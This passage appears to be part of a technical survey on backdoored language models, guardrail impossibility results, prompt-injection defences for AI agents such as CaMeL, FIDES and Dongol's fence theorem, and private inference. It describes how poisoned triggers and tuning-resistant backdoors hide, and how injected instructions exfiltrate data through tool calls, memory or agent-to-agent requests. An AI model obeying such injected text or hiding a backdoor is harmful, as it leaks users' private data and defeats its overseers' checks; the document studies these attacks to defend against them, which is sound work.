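The 2022 theorems concern a supplier who controls the model or its random numbers. Kaneko (October 2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that someone who can only poison the training data has less power. This attacker has to use labelled examples to teach the model which inputs are triggers. The attack fails if the model can't learn this rule, and if it can, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule too by running the same training procedure.

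Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied the numbers by 16 secret weights, added them up, and took the remainder after division by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the results on new lists were:

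| | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rule | 86% to 94% correct | 85% to 93% correct |
| Hard rule | 50% to 51% correct | 48% to 51% correct |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Under the hard rule, the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. Both rules depended on a secret, so secrecy alone didn't protect the backdoor.

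The argument is sound within its assumptions, but it makes the strong assumption that the defender has a representative set of inputs, labelled to show which are triggers. A company that has such a set already knows about the backdoor. The 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used might be in a developer's archive, but nobody would have labelled them.

Kaneko partly tested this with a program that searches a suspect model for possible triggers. The tests used backdoors that activated only if certain strings all appeared in the input. With one or two strings, the labels from this search worked as well as the true ones. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed. An attacker may therefore still be able to hide a backdoor by making its triggers hard to find.

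The theorem also assumes that the defender has the model's weights, which most customers of a commercial chatbot don't. The attacker can influence training only through labels, and the poisoned examples must resemble the inputs that will later trigger the backdoor. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who designs special training inputs around a secret key. It also doesn't cover the bank's supplier, so it doesn't conflict with the 2022 result.

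### Filters and fixed guardrails

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, a filter with less computing power than the model it guards cannot catch everything harmful.

In a June 2026 news release, NIST, the US standards agency, made the broader claim that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) gives the proof. It relies on Kurt Gödel's 1931 discovery that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved, and it needs no cryptographic assumption.

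The unprovable statements in Vassilev's proof have the form "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than $n$". Suppose a checker could prove such a statement for a very large $n$. A program shorter than $n$ could then search through all possible proofs, find this one and print the prompt, which would contradict the statement.

This argument doesn't support the claim about guardrails. The statement concerns the length of the programs that can print a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without knowing that length. A filter that refuses everything would block every harmful prompt, so a theorem about filters must require that they let harmless requests through. Ball and colleagues require this, but Vassilev's theorem doesn't. Real models also limit prompt length, so a complete list of forbidden prompts would be finite, though far too long to write down.

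NIST recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating the guardrails, and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. This is still good practical advice. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve published defences, which supports the advice better than Gödel's theorem does.

### Who chooses the hard case?

An impossibility theorem often shows that a bad case exists without showing that such cases are common. How much this matters depends on who chooses the case. No adversary designed the task of recognising cats, so the existence of a different task with hidden primes is weak evidence about whether recognising cats is hard.

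Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses in cryptography. Their example is a 2016 attack on programs running on the Ethereum blockchain, in which thieves took more than $60 million by using a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical. The argument is good where an adversary can bring about the contrived case, as those thieves could. It is weaker where a filter guards a model built by an honest developer, who has no reason to build the model in the proof.

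Even if such backdoors are rare, that is little reassurance to the bank, because the black-box theorem applies to every training procedure and the person who would profit from the backdoor also builds the model. Testing models can't show how common these backdoors are, since the tests would miss them.

The bank could instead train the model a little further to try to destroy the backdoor, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this may not work. A supplier can rewrite any neural network as one of similar size that gives the same answers and doesn't change under further training by gradient descent. The bank could also supply the random numbers itself and demand proof that the supplier used them in the agreed procedure. This would prevent the white-box attack on random features, but training would take more computation, and it wouldn't help a bank that relies on the supplier to choose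 the procedure.

The supplier's customers must also be able to alter their applications. If the bank rounds requested amounts to the nearest thousand and takes incomes from tax records, an applicant has fewer places to hide a signature, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

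## Can an AI agent be secure if its language model can be fooled?

A bank that limits what applicants can alter on a form is safer even if its loan model has a backdoor. Designers of AI agents can take the same approach to prompt injection by assuming that an attacker will sometimes steer the model and using ordinary software around the model to limit what it can do. Since 2025, researchers have built several such systems and proved theorems about some of them.

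### Instructions and data in one sequence

An agent works in a loop. A program sends the language model the conversation so far, and the model replies with text or with a request to use a tool, such as one that reads mail. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. Before each call, the program joins the whole conversation into a single string, as Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. That string can contain the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email.

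Databases had a similar problem with SQL injection. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. Language models have no separate input for data. A developer can put markers around an email, but the markers are just more text. *AgentSecBench* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) points out that nothing in the model's arithmetic forces the influence of the marked text to zero. The email has to have some influence, because a model that ignored it couldn't summarise it.

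Developers can still train a model to use an email's content without obeying it, and this has made injections succeed less often. But adaptive attacks broke all twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues tested. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security organisation OWASP, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

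### CaMeL

In 2023 Simon Willison proposed dividing an agent's work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and uses tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, builds a complete system on this idea.

1. The privileged model sees the request and a description of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the notes, has them summarised and emails the summary to Julie.
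2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the notes in a variable and never shows them to the privileged model.
3. The interpreter passes the notes to the quarantined model and stores the summary in another variable.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its sources and with the people who may read it. The summary inherits the tags of the notes.
5. Before the email goes out, a policy, also written as ordinary code, examines the recipient and the tags and allows or blocks the call.

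If someone has hidden the instruction "forward these notes to me" in the notes, the quarantined model may follow it, but it can only return a bad summary. The program still sends just one email, to Julie.

*CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that isolating the planner doesn't stop an adversary from changing the data in an otherwise correct call, which is why the tags are there. Suppose the user had asked the assistant to send the notes to the chair, whose address is in the notes. An attacker who can edit the notes could replace that address, and the program would still run as planned. A policy that lets only authorised readers receive the notes would block the email.

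Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, travel and Slack accounts. The benchmark can insert prompt injections into these accounts. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

Other researchers found a larger drop in completed tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the same benchmark. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that CaMeL completes half as many banking tasks when its policy checks are on. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents.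 CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

Some of this loss comes from planning in advance. The privileged model has to write code that extracts a date from a tool's output before anyone has seen the output, so developers must document the format of every tool's output. Stronger models are better at writing such code, so the loss will probably keep shrinking. But even a stronger model can't complete a task if the policy forbids a tool call that the task needs.

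### FIDES and information-flow labels

FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose each step as it goes and tracks what data has influenced the model. Every piece of data carries two labels. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result carries the restrictions of both. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both. If either document is untrusted, so is the text.

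The software checks these labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it is based only on trusted data. Another allows a message to be sent only if every recipient is permitted to read everything in it.

These rules are very restrictive for an ordinary agent, because one untrusted email makes the whole conversation untrusted. In tests with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, an ordinary agent completed 98.8% of AgentDojo's banking tasks without the checks and 37.5% with them. FIDES therefore stores untrusted results in variables, as CaMeL does, and gives the planner only the variables' names. The planner can query a quarantined model about the contents and restrict the form of the answer.

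For example, a user may ask the agent to check the latest emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar. The planner's next step depends on whether there is a request, so the quarantined model answers only yes or no. A policy can allow that answer because an attacker can't fit an instruction into a single bit. A second query extracts the date and the participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading it. The attacker can still cause a false calendar entry.

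With the checks on, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, and none of the benchmark's attacks succeeded. Without the checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. The checks reduce how many of *AgentDojo*'s banking and Slack tasks the agent completes, partly because over 40% of those tasks require it to decide what to do from data it has read.

Consulting the planner repeatedly also takes more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent used, and the FIDES version added 29.6 times as many.

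### Noninterference

Computer scientists have had an exact definition of "no leak" since 1982, when Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced *noninterference*, the property that what an observer sees does not depend on the protected information. Let $a$ be the emails that an attacker sends to an agent and $s$ the user's private data. The agent satisfies noninterference if

$$\text{View}(a,s_1)=\text{View}(a,s_2)$$

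for all emails $a$ and all possible private data $s_1$ and $s_2$, where the view is everything the attacker gets to observe. This resembles the security game for ciphers, with private data in place of Eve's two messages.

A useful agent violates this definition. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a calendar assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's free times. The assistant sends different replies for users with different calendars, as those users want. The usual remedy, *declassification*, is to list the information the system may release, but somebody has to write a new list for each task.

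Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy, a weaker property than noninterference, because noninterference would forbid nearly every publicly visible action once the agent had read something secret. Explicit secrecy prevents the agent from copying secret data into a message, but lets secrets influence which action the agent takes. If an agent books a cancer specialist after one test result and a physiotherapist after another, the clinic learns something about the result even though the booking doesn't mention it.

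CaMeL is designed to track such influence, but Garby and colleagues found a gap. Suppose a program sets a variable called "rich" to true, then changes it to false if the user's bank balance is low. CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change is executed. If the balance is high, the change is skipped and "rich" remains public, although its value now reveals that the balance is high. The program can then send an email that depends on it. An attacker can't write this program, since the privileged model writes it from the user's request, but an innocent program could have the same structure.

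Garby and colleagues also found that an attacker may learn one bit from whether a policy blocked an attempt. CaMeL retries failed programs in a loop that its tracking doesn't cover, so the leak can repeat. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to find a balance between zero and a million dollars.

They responded by designing a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including programs that ask a model to write code and then run it, and checked the proof with the software Lean. The theorem does not rule out programs leaking information by failing to finish. An agent written in the language completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

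### Comparison with an agent that never obeys

Dongol's framework, published in November 2026, avoids the list of permitted releases by comparing the agent with an imaginary *reference agent*, whose model never obeys an instruction in untrusted text. The two agents are otherwise identical. Both carry out the same plan, and a monitor allows or denies every tool call. Trusted software fixes the plan, based on the user's request, before the agent reads anything untrusted.

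Write $O(a,s)$ for what the attacker sees of the real agent and $V(a,s)$ for what the attacker sees of the reference agent. The real agent is *relatively secure* if, whenever

$$O(a,s_1)\neq O(a,s_2)$$

for some emails $a$, there are also emails $a'$ for which

$$V(a',s_1)\neq V(a',s_2)$$

So if an agent is relatively secure, an attacker who can tell two secrets apart with an injection could also do so without one. If an email contains the instruction "send your calendar", the calendar assistant may follow it and still be relatively secure, because a genuine meeting request would have produced the same calendar. If the injection also obtains a password reset code, the assistant is not relatively secure, because the reference agent never sends that code to anyone.

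The idea comes from research on Spectre, an attack on processors that run instructions ahead of time based on a guess. The question there was whether guessing makes a processor leak anything it would not otherwise leak.

### The email summary, with and without a fence

In Dongol's simplest example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The plan is to read her account number, read the email and show her a summary. The agent also has a tool that fetches web pages, though the plan doesn't use it.

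The attacker's email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site and put the account number in the page's address. Suppose the model follows it. If the account number is 1234, the attacker's site receives a request containing 1234, and if it is 5678, the request contains 5678. The reference agent never fetches a page, so the attacker sees nothing in either case, whatever email they send. The real agent leaks something the reference agent doesn't, so it isn't relatively secure.

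Now suppose the monitor withdraws the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. Dongol calls this a *fence*. The model can still request the page, but the monitor blocks the request. The attacker sees nothing, regardless of the account number, and Alice still gets her summary.

The fence has to come before or together with the first untrusted text. Dongol tests this with an agent that can send messages and whose plan has to withdraw that ability itself:

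| Order of steps | Result |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read the secret, withdraw sending | Leaks, because the model can send the secret before the last step |
| Read the email, withdraw sending, read the secret | Leaks anything private that the agent remembers from earlier |
| Withdraw sending, read the email, read the secret | Secure |

On a processor, a barrier just before the dangerous instruction is enough, because a wrong guess can only make the processor run instructions already in the program. A prompt injection adds a new instruction, which the model may carry out at any time after reading it.

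Dongol's *fence theorem* generalises the example. It states that withdrawing the right tools at the first untrusted read makes every plan relatively secure, under these conditions:

- Each injected instruction asks for a single tool call, and the fence covers every tool that such an instruction could call.
- Nothing gives those tools back later in the run.
- The moments at which the model obeys follow a schedule that doesn't depend on the secrets or the monitor's answers. The contents of the injected call may depend on anything in the agent's memory.
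- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or the monitor's refusals.
- Trusted software carries out the plan, and every tool call and every read of untrusted text goes through the monitor.

The proof compares the two agents step by step. When the real model attempts an injected call, the monitor denies it and leaves no trace, while the reference agent waits. At every other step, both agents do the same thing. The theorem therefore differs from a measured attack success rate because it requires no estimate of how often the model obeys injected instructions.

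The fence also blocks legitimate calls. For example, an agent can't reply to an email it has read if the fence has withdrawn the sending tool. Relative security doesn't measure this loss because the reference agent has the same monitor, so even a monitor that refuses every call trivially satisfies the definition.

An agent that handles one email after another needs its tools back. Dongol proves that the monitor can safely return them at the start of a fresh session, when the earlier emails are no longer in the model's input, provided that the model doesn't keep obeying injections forever. But a fresh session doesn't always remove an injection. In a 2024 attack, a web page made ChatGPT save an instruction in its long-term memory, which later conversations loaded. The monitor would have to treat that memory as untrusted text too.

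### Verdicts on 25 agents

Dongol applied the definition to 25 small example agents and checked the results with the proof software Isabelle/HOL. Ten are secure, nine leak, and for six the verdict depends on what the attacker sees or how the model behaves. Some of the results are surprising:

| Protection | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The user approves the agent's next message, whatever it says | Leaks: an injected message can use up the approval first |
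| The user approves the exact text of a message | Secure, unless the attacker can time the messages |
| The agent may send one message, and does so before reading the email | Secure against injected messages |
| The agent may send one message, but needs it after reading the email | Leaks: the injected message can go first |
| Markers ask the model not to obey the email | Leaks, unless the model respects the markers |
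| CaMeL-style tags stop private data from leaving | Secure, but they block the honest reply too; leaks if the attacker can read refused messages |
| The same tags, with a plan that sends 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer | Leaks one bit |

Exact approval can leak a secret through timing. The model may try to send a secret just before the agent sends the approved text. If the secret matches that text, the monitor allows the injected message, and the text goes out one step early. An attacker who notices this learns the secret.

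The examples are test cases for the definition, not full implementations of the defences. Several of the "secure" verdicts cover only the attack in the example, while the fence theorem covers a whole class of attacks.

Dongol points out a weakness in the definition. If the plan lets anyone guess a six-digit code and learn whether the guess is right, an attacker could tell any two codes apart by guessing one of them. An injection that reveals the entire code therefore counts as relatively secure, even though an honest agent reveals only whether each guess is right. A stricter version of the definition fixes this by requiring that the comparison emails not depend on the secret. The fence also satisfies the stricter version.

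### Secure agents in an insecure system

Combining two secure agents can produce an insecure one. An agent that can only read Alice's mail is secure, and so is one that can only fetch web pages, but an agent that can do both can leak her mail.

Dongol's framework doesn't cover systems in which agents give each other tasks, but Peters-Gill and colleagues found the same difficulty in one. They connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications. The first agent fetched the applications from a database, where someone had planted an instruction to email the applications to an outside address. The coordinating agent correctly treated the text as untrusted data, but then put the summary into its request to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the request as a trusted instruction from its user, so its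 privileged model planned an extra email to the outside address.

The remedy is to split each request between agents into instructions and data that the receiving planner never sees, much as databases separated commands from data. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent. With the separated requests, none succeeded. GPT-5.5 had resisted every attack without any of these defenses, but the test used only a fixed set of attacks.

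### AgentSecBench and AgentCrypt

AgentSecBench defines security with a game closer to the one for ciphers. An adversary chooses the untrusted text that an agent reads and wins if the agent breaks a stated rule, for instance by revealing another customer's record. The agent is secure if, for every efficient adversary,

$$\left|\Pr[\text{violation}\mid\text{adversary's text}]-\Pr[\text{violation}\mid\text{harmless text}]\right|\leq\varepsilon$$

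where both texts contain the same permitted information. This allows for a small chance of failure, which relative security doesn't. On the other hand, a person has to specify what information is permitted, while Dongol's reference agent settles that automatically.

The benchmark can test only part of this definition. It plants a distinctive string in the text and checks whether the string appears in the agent's answer. An agent that repeats the string is insecure, but one that leaked the secret by paraphrasing it would still pass.

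Alpay and Alpay also calculate how filters before and after the model combine. As an illustration, suppose a filter fails to remove a forbidden instruction 10% of the time. The model then proposes the forbidden action half the time if it sees the instruction and 0.1% of the time if it doesn't, and a final check misses 2% of forbidden actions. The bound on the overall risk is

$$0.02\times(0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.001)\approx0.1\%$$

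This is an average over a given set of attacks. An attacker who finds one instruction that gets past both the filter and the final check succeeds half the time. The fence has no such exceptions if the monitor works as specified.

*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo et al., 2025) gives the adversary more power over the model. It treats the agent as *semi-malicious*, which in cryptography usually means that an adversary follows the prescribed program but chooses its random numbers. A language model picks its words partly at random, so this adversary can select any answer that the model has some chance of giving. It could also wait for a particular secret before misbehaving, which the fence theorem doesn't allow.

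AgentCrypt can tolerate a fooled model because its protection doesn't depend on what the model does. Before the agent receives a database entry, a tool encrypts it with a key that only authorised people have. In one example, a personnel officer wants to tell Alice the salary of Aron, who works for her, but confuses him with Aaron, who doesn't. The agent fetches Aaron's salary, and Alice receives a message she can't decrypt.

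When the agent computes something from several entries, only people allowed to read all of those entries can read the result. Otherwise, Alice could ask for "my salary if Charlie earns over $100,000, and Bob's salary if not", and work out from the answer whether Charlie earns that much. In tests on 914 scenarios, the agents reasoned correctly in at least 84%, and the system preserved privacy in all 914.

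This guarantee covers only data that somebody has labelled correctly, and it doesn't ensure that the agent does what the user asked. Similarly, encryption can't control what an authorised person's software does with a message after decrypting it.

### Gaps in the guarantees

Many agents choose every tool call as they read. They have no plan made before they see the untrusted text, so there is no reference agent to compare them with, and Dongol's framework doesn't apply. A user who asks an agent to "do the tasks on my to-do list" wants this behaviour. FIDES can handle some of these requests by reducing the untrusted text to a choice from a short list of actions, such as scheduling a meeting or forwarding an email, but only if someone can write the list in advance.

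Relative security also covers only leaks, so an agent can meet the definition even if an injection makes it delete files or buy a worthless licence key without revealing anything. CaMeL and FIDES can block some of these actions, but they can't keep wrong information out of a permitted one. Agents that use a screen are particularly exposed because they rely on a model to choose where to click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, an attack that altered pixels on the screen got past the checks even when the system used a second model that read the page's underlying code.

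Attackers can sometimes learn secrets from how long an agent takes or from an error message. Each security guarantee covers only what its definition lets the attacker observe. Similarly, the chosen-plaintext game in cryptography does not let the attacker measure how much power a chip draws.

People still have to decide what to trust. Strangers who can send invitations to a user's calendar can also write instructions there, even though the calendar looks like the user's own data. A user who is asked to confirm each doubtful action may get tired and approve everything, as Costa and colleagues note.

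Companies have begun to adopt parts of these designs. In December 2025 Google described the protections for the AI agent in its Chrome browser, and named Willison's two-model pattern and CaMeL among its inspirations. A second model reviews each action the agent proposes and can veto it. This model receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on a malicious page can't reach it directly. Other software limits which websites the agent may read from and act on. The reviewer is also a language model, though, so there is no proof that its decisions are correct.

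## Can models be trained and used on data that must stay secret?

The defences for AI agents described so far assume that the company running the model is honest, and they let that company read every email the agent reads. A hospital that wants to use a cloud company's model on patient records may not accept this. A model trained on the records could also reveal them to its users, even if nobody at the cloud company sees them.

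Hiding data from whoever does the computing is a separate problem from limiting what the result reveals. Secret sharing, encrypted computation and secure hardware address the first problem. Differential privacy addresses the second, but lets whoever does the computing see all the data.

### An average of three salaries

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol want to know their average salary without telling each other what they earn. In thousands of dollars, Ann earns 48, Bob 60 and Carol 87. They agree to keep only the last three digits of every sum, so that 1,195 becomes 195.

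Ann picks two random numbers from 0 to 999, say 312 and 905, and works out that a third number, 831, brings the total to 48. She keeps 312, privately gives 905 to Bob and 831 to Carol, and has now split her salary into *shares*. This is *secret sharing*. Bob and Carol split their salaries the same way:

| | Ann holds | Bob holds | Carol holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of Ann's 48 | 312 | 905 | 831 |
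| Shares of Bob's 60 | 744 | 127 | 189 |
| Shares of Carol's 87 | 530 | 268 | 289 |
| Sum | 586 | 300 | 309 |

Each person announces the sum of their column. The three sums add up to 195, so the average is 65.

The share Bob holds of Ann's salary is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 999, whatever she earns, so no amount of computing power would help him work out her salary from it. The same is true of the one-time pad. He does learn the total, and by subtracting his own 60 he finds that Ann and Carol earn 135 together. If Bob and Carol work together, they can subtract both of their salaries and get Ann's. No way of computing the average could prevent that, because they can calculate her salary from the average and their own salaries.

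The method also relies on everyone following the rules. Carol could announce 609 instead of 309, and the others would believe the average was 165. Cryptographers call a participant *semi-honest*, or honest but curious, if they follow the procedure but try to learn what they can from it, and *malicious* if they may depart from it in any way.

### Multi-party computation

*Multi-party computation* extends this idea from averages to any calculation, including running a language model. A user splits a prompt into shares and sends them to two or three servers, which compute shares of the answer.

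Each server can add shares, or multiply them by a publicly known weight, without contacting the others. To multiply two secret numbers $x$ and $y$, the servers have to communicate. In a method that Donald Beaver published in 1991, they start with shares of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and of their product $c$. They reveal $x-a$ and $y-b$, which look random because $a$ and $b$ are, and then compute shares of

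$$xy=(x-a)(y-b)+(x-a)\,b+(y-b)\,a+c$$

If $x=6$, $y=7$, $a=4$ and $b=5$, the servers reveal 2 and 2, and the formula gives $4+10+8+20=42$. The servers must use fresh random numbers every time. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) points out that if the same random number masks two secrets, the difference between the masked values equals the difference between the secrets. WEP leaked information about Wi-Fi packets in the same way.

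Comparing two secret numbers, or taking an exponential, takes many more messages. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) explain in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that, as a result, the usually quick steps between a language model's matrix multiplications become the slow ones under multi-party computation. Normally, the matrix multiplications take most of the time.

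The user has to trust that the servers don't pool their shares, so different organisations should run them. Most designs also assume that the servers follow the procedure. Das and colleagues reviewed 62 systems for private language models and similar networks, and found that 55 assume a semi-honest adversary and only four assume a malicious one.

Narrowing the threat model can greatly reduce the amount of data servers must send. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug--Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes a small neural network that predicts whether a drug will bind to a protein. Each prediction needed 41.5 megabytes of traffic from each server when the drug, the protein and the network's weights were all secret, but only half a megabyte when just the drug was secret and the network was designed for that case.

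### Homomorphic encryption

*Homomorphic encryption* lets one server compute on encrypted data without the key. The toy version of RSA described earlier already allows multiplication. It encrypts 2 as 8 and 4 as 31. Anyone can multiply these ciphertexts to get 248, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 33. 17 is the encryption of 8, the product of 2 and 4.

Toy RSA can multiply but not add, and it always encrypts a number the same way, so it would lose the chosen-plaintext game. In 2009 Craig Gentry built the first *fully* homomorphic scheme, which can do both operations any number of times. That is enough for any computation, although the designer has to approximate functions such as exponentials with sums and products. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of these approximations without encryption and found that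 the model's perplexity rose only slightly, from 12.67 to 12.79.

The slowest step is usually bootstrapping, in which the server refreshes a ciphertext so that it can keep computing on it. In the scheme most often used for language models, a ciphertext can go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row before it needs a refresh. In *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, Kanpak and Unat (2026) cut the number of refreshes needed to generate one token with the smallest version of GPT-2 from 11,751 to 1,072 by reusing earlier results.

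The user holds the only key and doesn't have to trust the server to keep the prompt secret. The user does have to trust a hardness assumption about structured lattices, the kind that the quantum algorithm of November 2026 attacks. A patient cloud company could store ciphertexts today and try to decrypt them if that attack improves. Fan and colleagues also assume that the server follows the procedure. A malicious server could run a cheaper model or return nonsense, and the user would have no direct way to tell. (Zero-knowledge proofs can help with that.)

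Homomorphic encryption can also protect training data. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan describe a scheme in which the trainer computes on encrypted examples and obtains an encrypted model. Several people hold shares of the key and decrypt only the finished model, so the data stays secret unless the keyholders conspire. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan call using this scheme for general fine-tuning of large language models "a scaling challenge".

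### Secure hardware

The third approach decrypts the data only inside a protected part of a chip, called a *trusted execution environment*. The chip encrypts the memory that a program uses, so the computer's owner can't read it. The chip also signs a statement of which program is running, and the user checks this statement before sending any data. Intel has sold processors with these environments since 2015, and NVIDIA added similar protection to its AI chips in 2023.

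In principle, this works even if the cloud company is malicious and controls the rest of the software, but the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the program. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan warn of bugs and side channels, such as the time a computation takes, and advise against trusting the companies blindly. Few outsiders can inspect a chip's design, whereas anyone can study the mathematics that secret sharing and encryption rely on.

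### What private inference costs

An unprotected model with 70 billion parameters takes tens of milliseconds to generate a token. The protected systems in the table either read a prompt or write an answer. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures how long it takes to read an encrypted prompt. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) estimates the time to write each token of the answer by adding up timings of the model's parts. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests secure hardware by comparing the same machine with and without protection.

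| Protection | Task | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret shares on two servers | GPT-2 reads 128 tokens | 1.07 seconds, 0.78 GB of traffic, 11.9 GB of single-use keys | Ma and colleagues |
| Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B reads 128 tokens | 94.5 seconds on one H100 chip, 25.3 on eight | You and colleagues |
| Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B writes one token | 5.2 minutes on one A100 chip | Yu, Ding and colleagues |
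| Homomorphic encryption, with the user offline | Smallest GPT-2 writes one token | 9.1 minutes on one H100 chip | Kanpak and Unat |
| Secure hardware | Running language models on B200 chips | 1% to 3% lower throughput | Asad and Grunseid |

At 5.2 minutes per token, a 200-token answer would take about 17 hours. In most homomorphic systems, the user has to decrypt each token and send it back before the server can compute the next one. Kanpak and Unat avoid this exchange by having the server choose each token while it is still encrypted, which is part of why such a small model takes so long.

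Das and colleagues estimate that a 70-billion-parameter model would cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to run with cryptographic protection as without. The largest model in their review with full protection, a record set in 2024, has 13 billion parameters. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the fastest kind of system would need about 1.4 terabytes of fresh keys for every query. Delivering them over a fast local network would take 20 minutes, ten times as long as the computation.

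Published figures are also hard to compare. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system generates a token with Llama-3-8B in under 100 seconds. When the ROSETTA researchers rebuilt that system for their own comparison, it took 8.2 minutes. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs among the systems they reviewed had published results that could be compared directly.

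Estimates of how much secure hardware slows a model also vary, but they are all small by comparison. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, a company in the secure-hardware business, found that standard software loses 30% to 40% of its performance unless someone configures it carefully. On the older H100 chip, Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a 4% to 8% loss of throughput, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports delays of 21% to 30%. Secure hardware is the only practical choice of the three for a large language model that has to answer within seconds, so privacy from the cloud company depends on trusting the chipmaker.

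Ma and colleagues note that hiding users' queries from the provider makes abuse harder to detect. The provider also couldn't screen prompts for jailbreaks in the usual way.

### The definition of differential privacy

None of these methods limits what someone can learn from a finished model. Bob and Carol could work out Ann's salary from the average, even if it was computed in perfect secrecy. Similarly, someone who can query a model may be able to tell whether a record was in its training data (membership inference) or get it to repeat training text word for word.

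Noninterference would rule this out by requiring that the model not depend on the records at all, but then it couldn't learn from them. *Differential privacy* instead limits how much the result may depend on any one record. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 at a conference on the theory of cryptography. Let $M$ be a randomised procedure, such as a training algorithm, and let $D$ and $D'$ be any two datasets that differ in one record. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outputs,

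$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means one record can change the probabilities less, and $\delta$ (delta) allows a small chance that this limit fails.

Suppose $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, and an observer thinks it equally likely that Ann's record was or wasn't in the training data. The observer then examines the model. Let $p$ be the probability of getting exactly this model with her record and $q$ the probability of getting it without. By Bayes' rule, the observer should now believe that her record was used with probability

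$$\frac{p}{p+q}\le\frac{e^{\varepsilon}q}{e^{\varepsilon}q+q}=\frac{e}{e+1}\approx 73\%$$

because the definition guarantees that $p$ is at most $e^{\varepsilon}q$. The definition also works with the datasets swapped, so the observer can't end up less than about 27% sure. An observer who starts out 1% sure can end up at most 2.7% sure.

A simple procedure that reaches this limit has a 73% chance of publishing the truth about whether Ann took part and a 27% chance of publishing the opposite. An observer who reads "yes" should then be exactly 73% sure that she took part.

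The bound holds regardless of what else the observer knows or how much computing power they have. It also still holds after any processing of the model that doesn't reuse the original data, a property that *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) states formally.

### Training with noise

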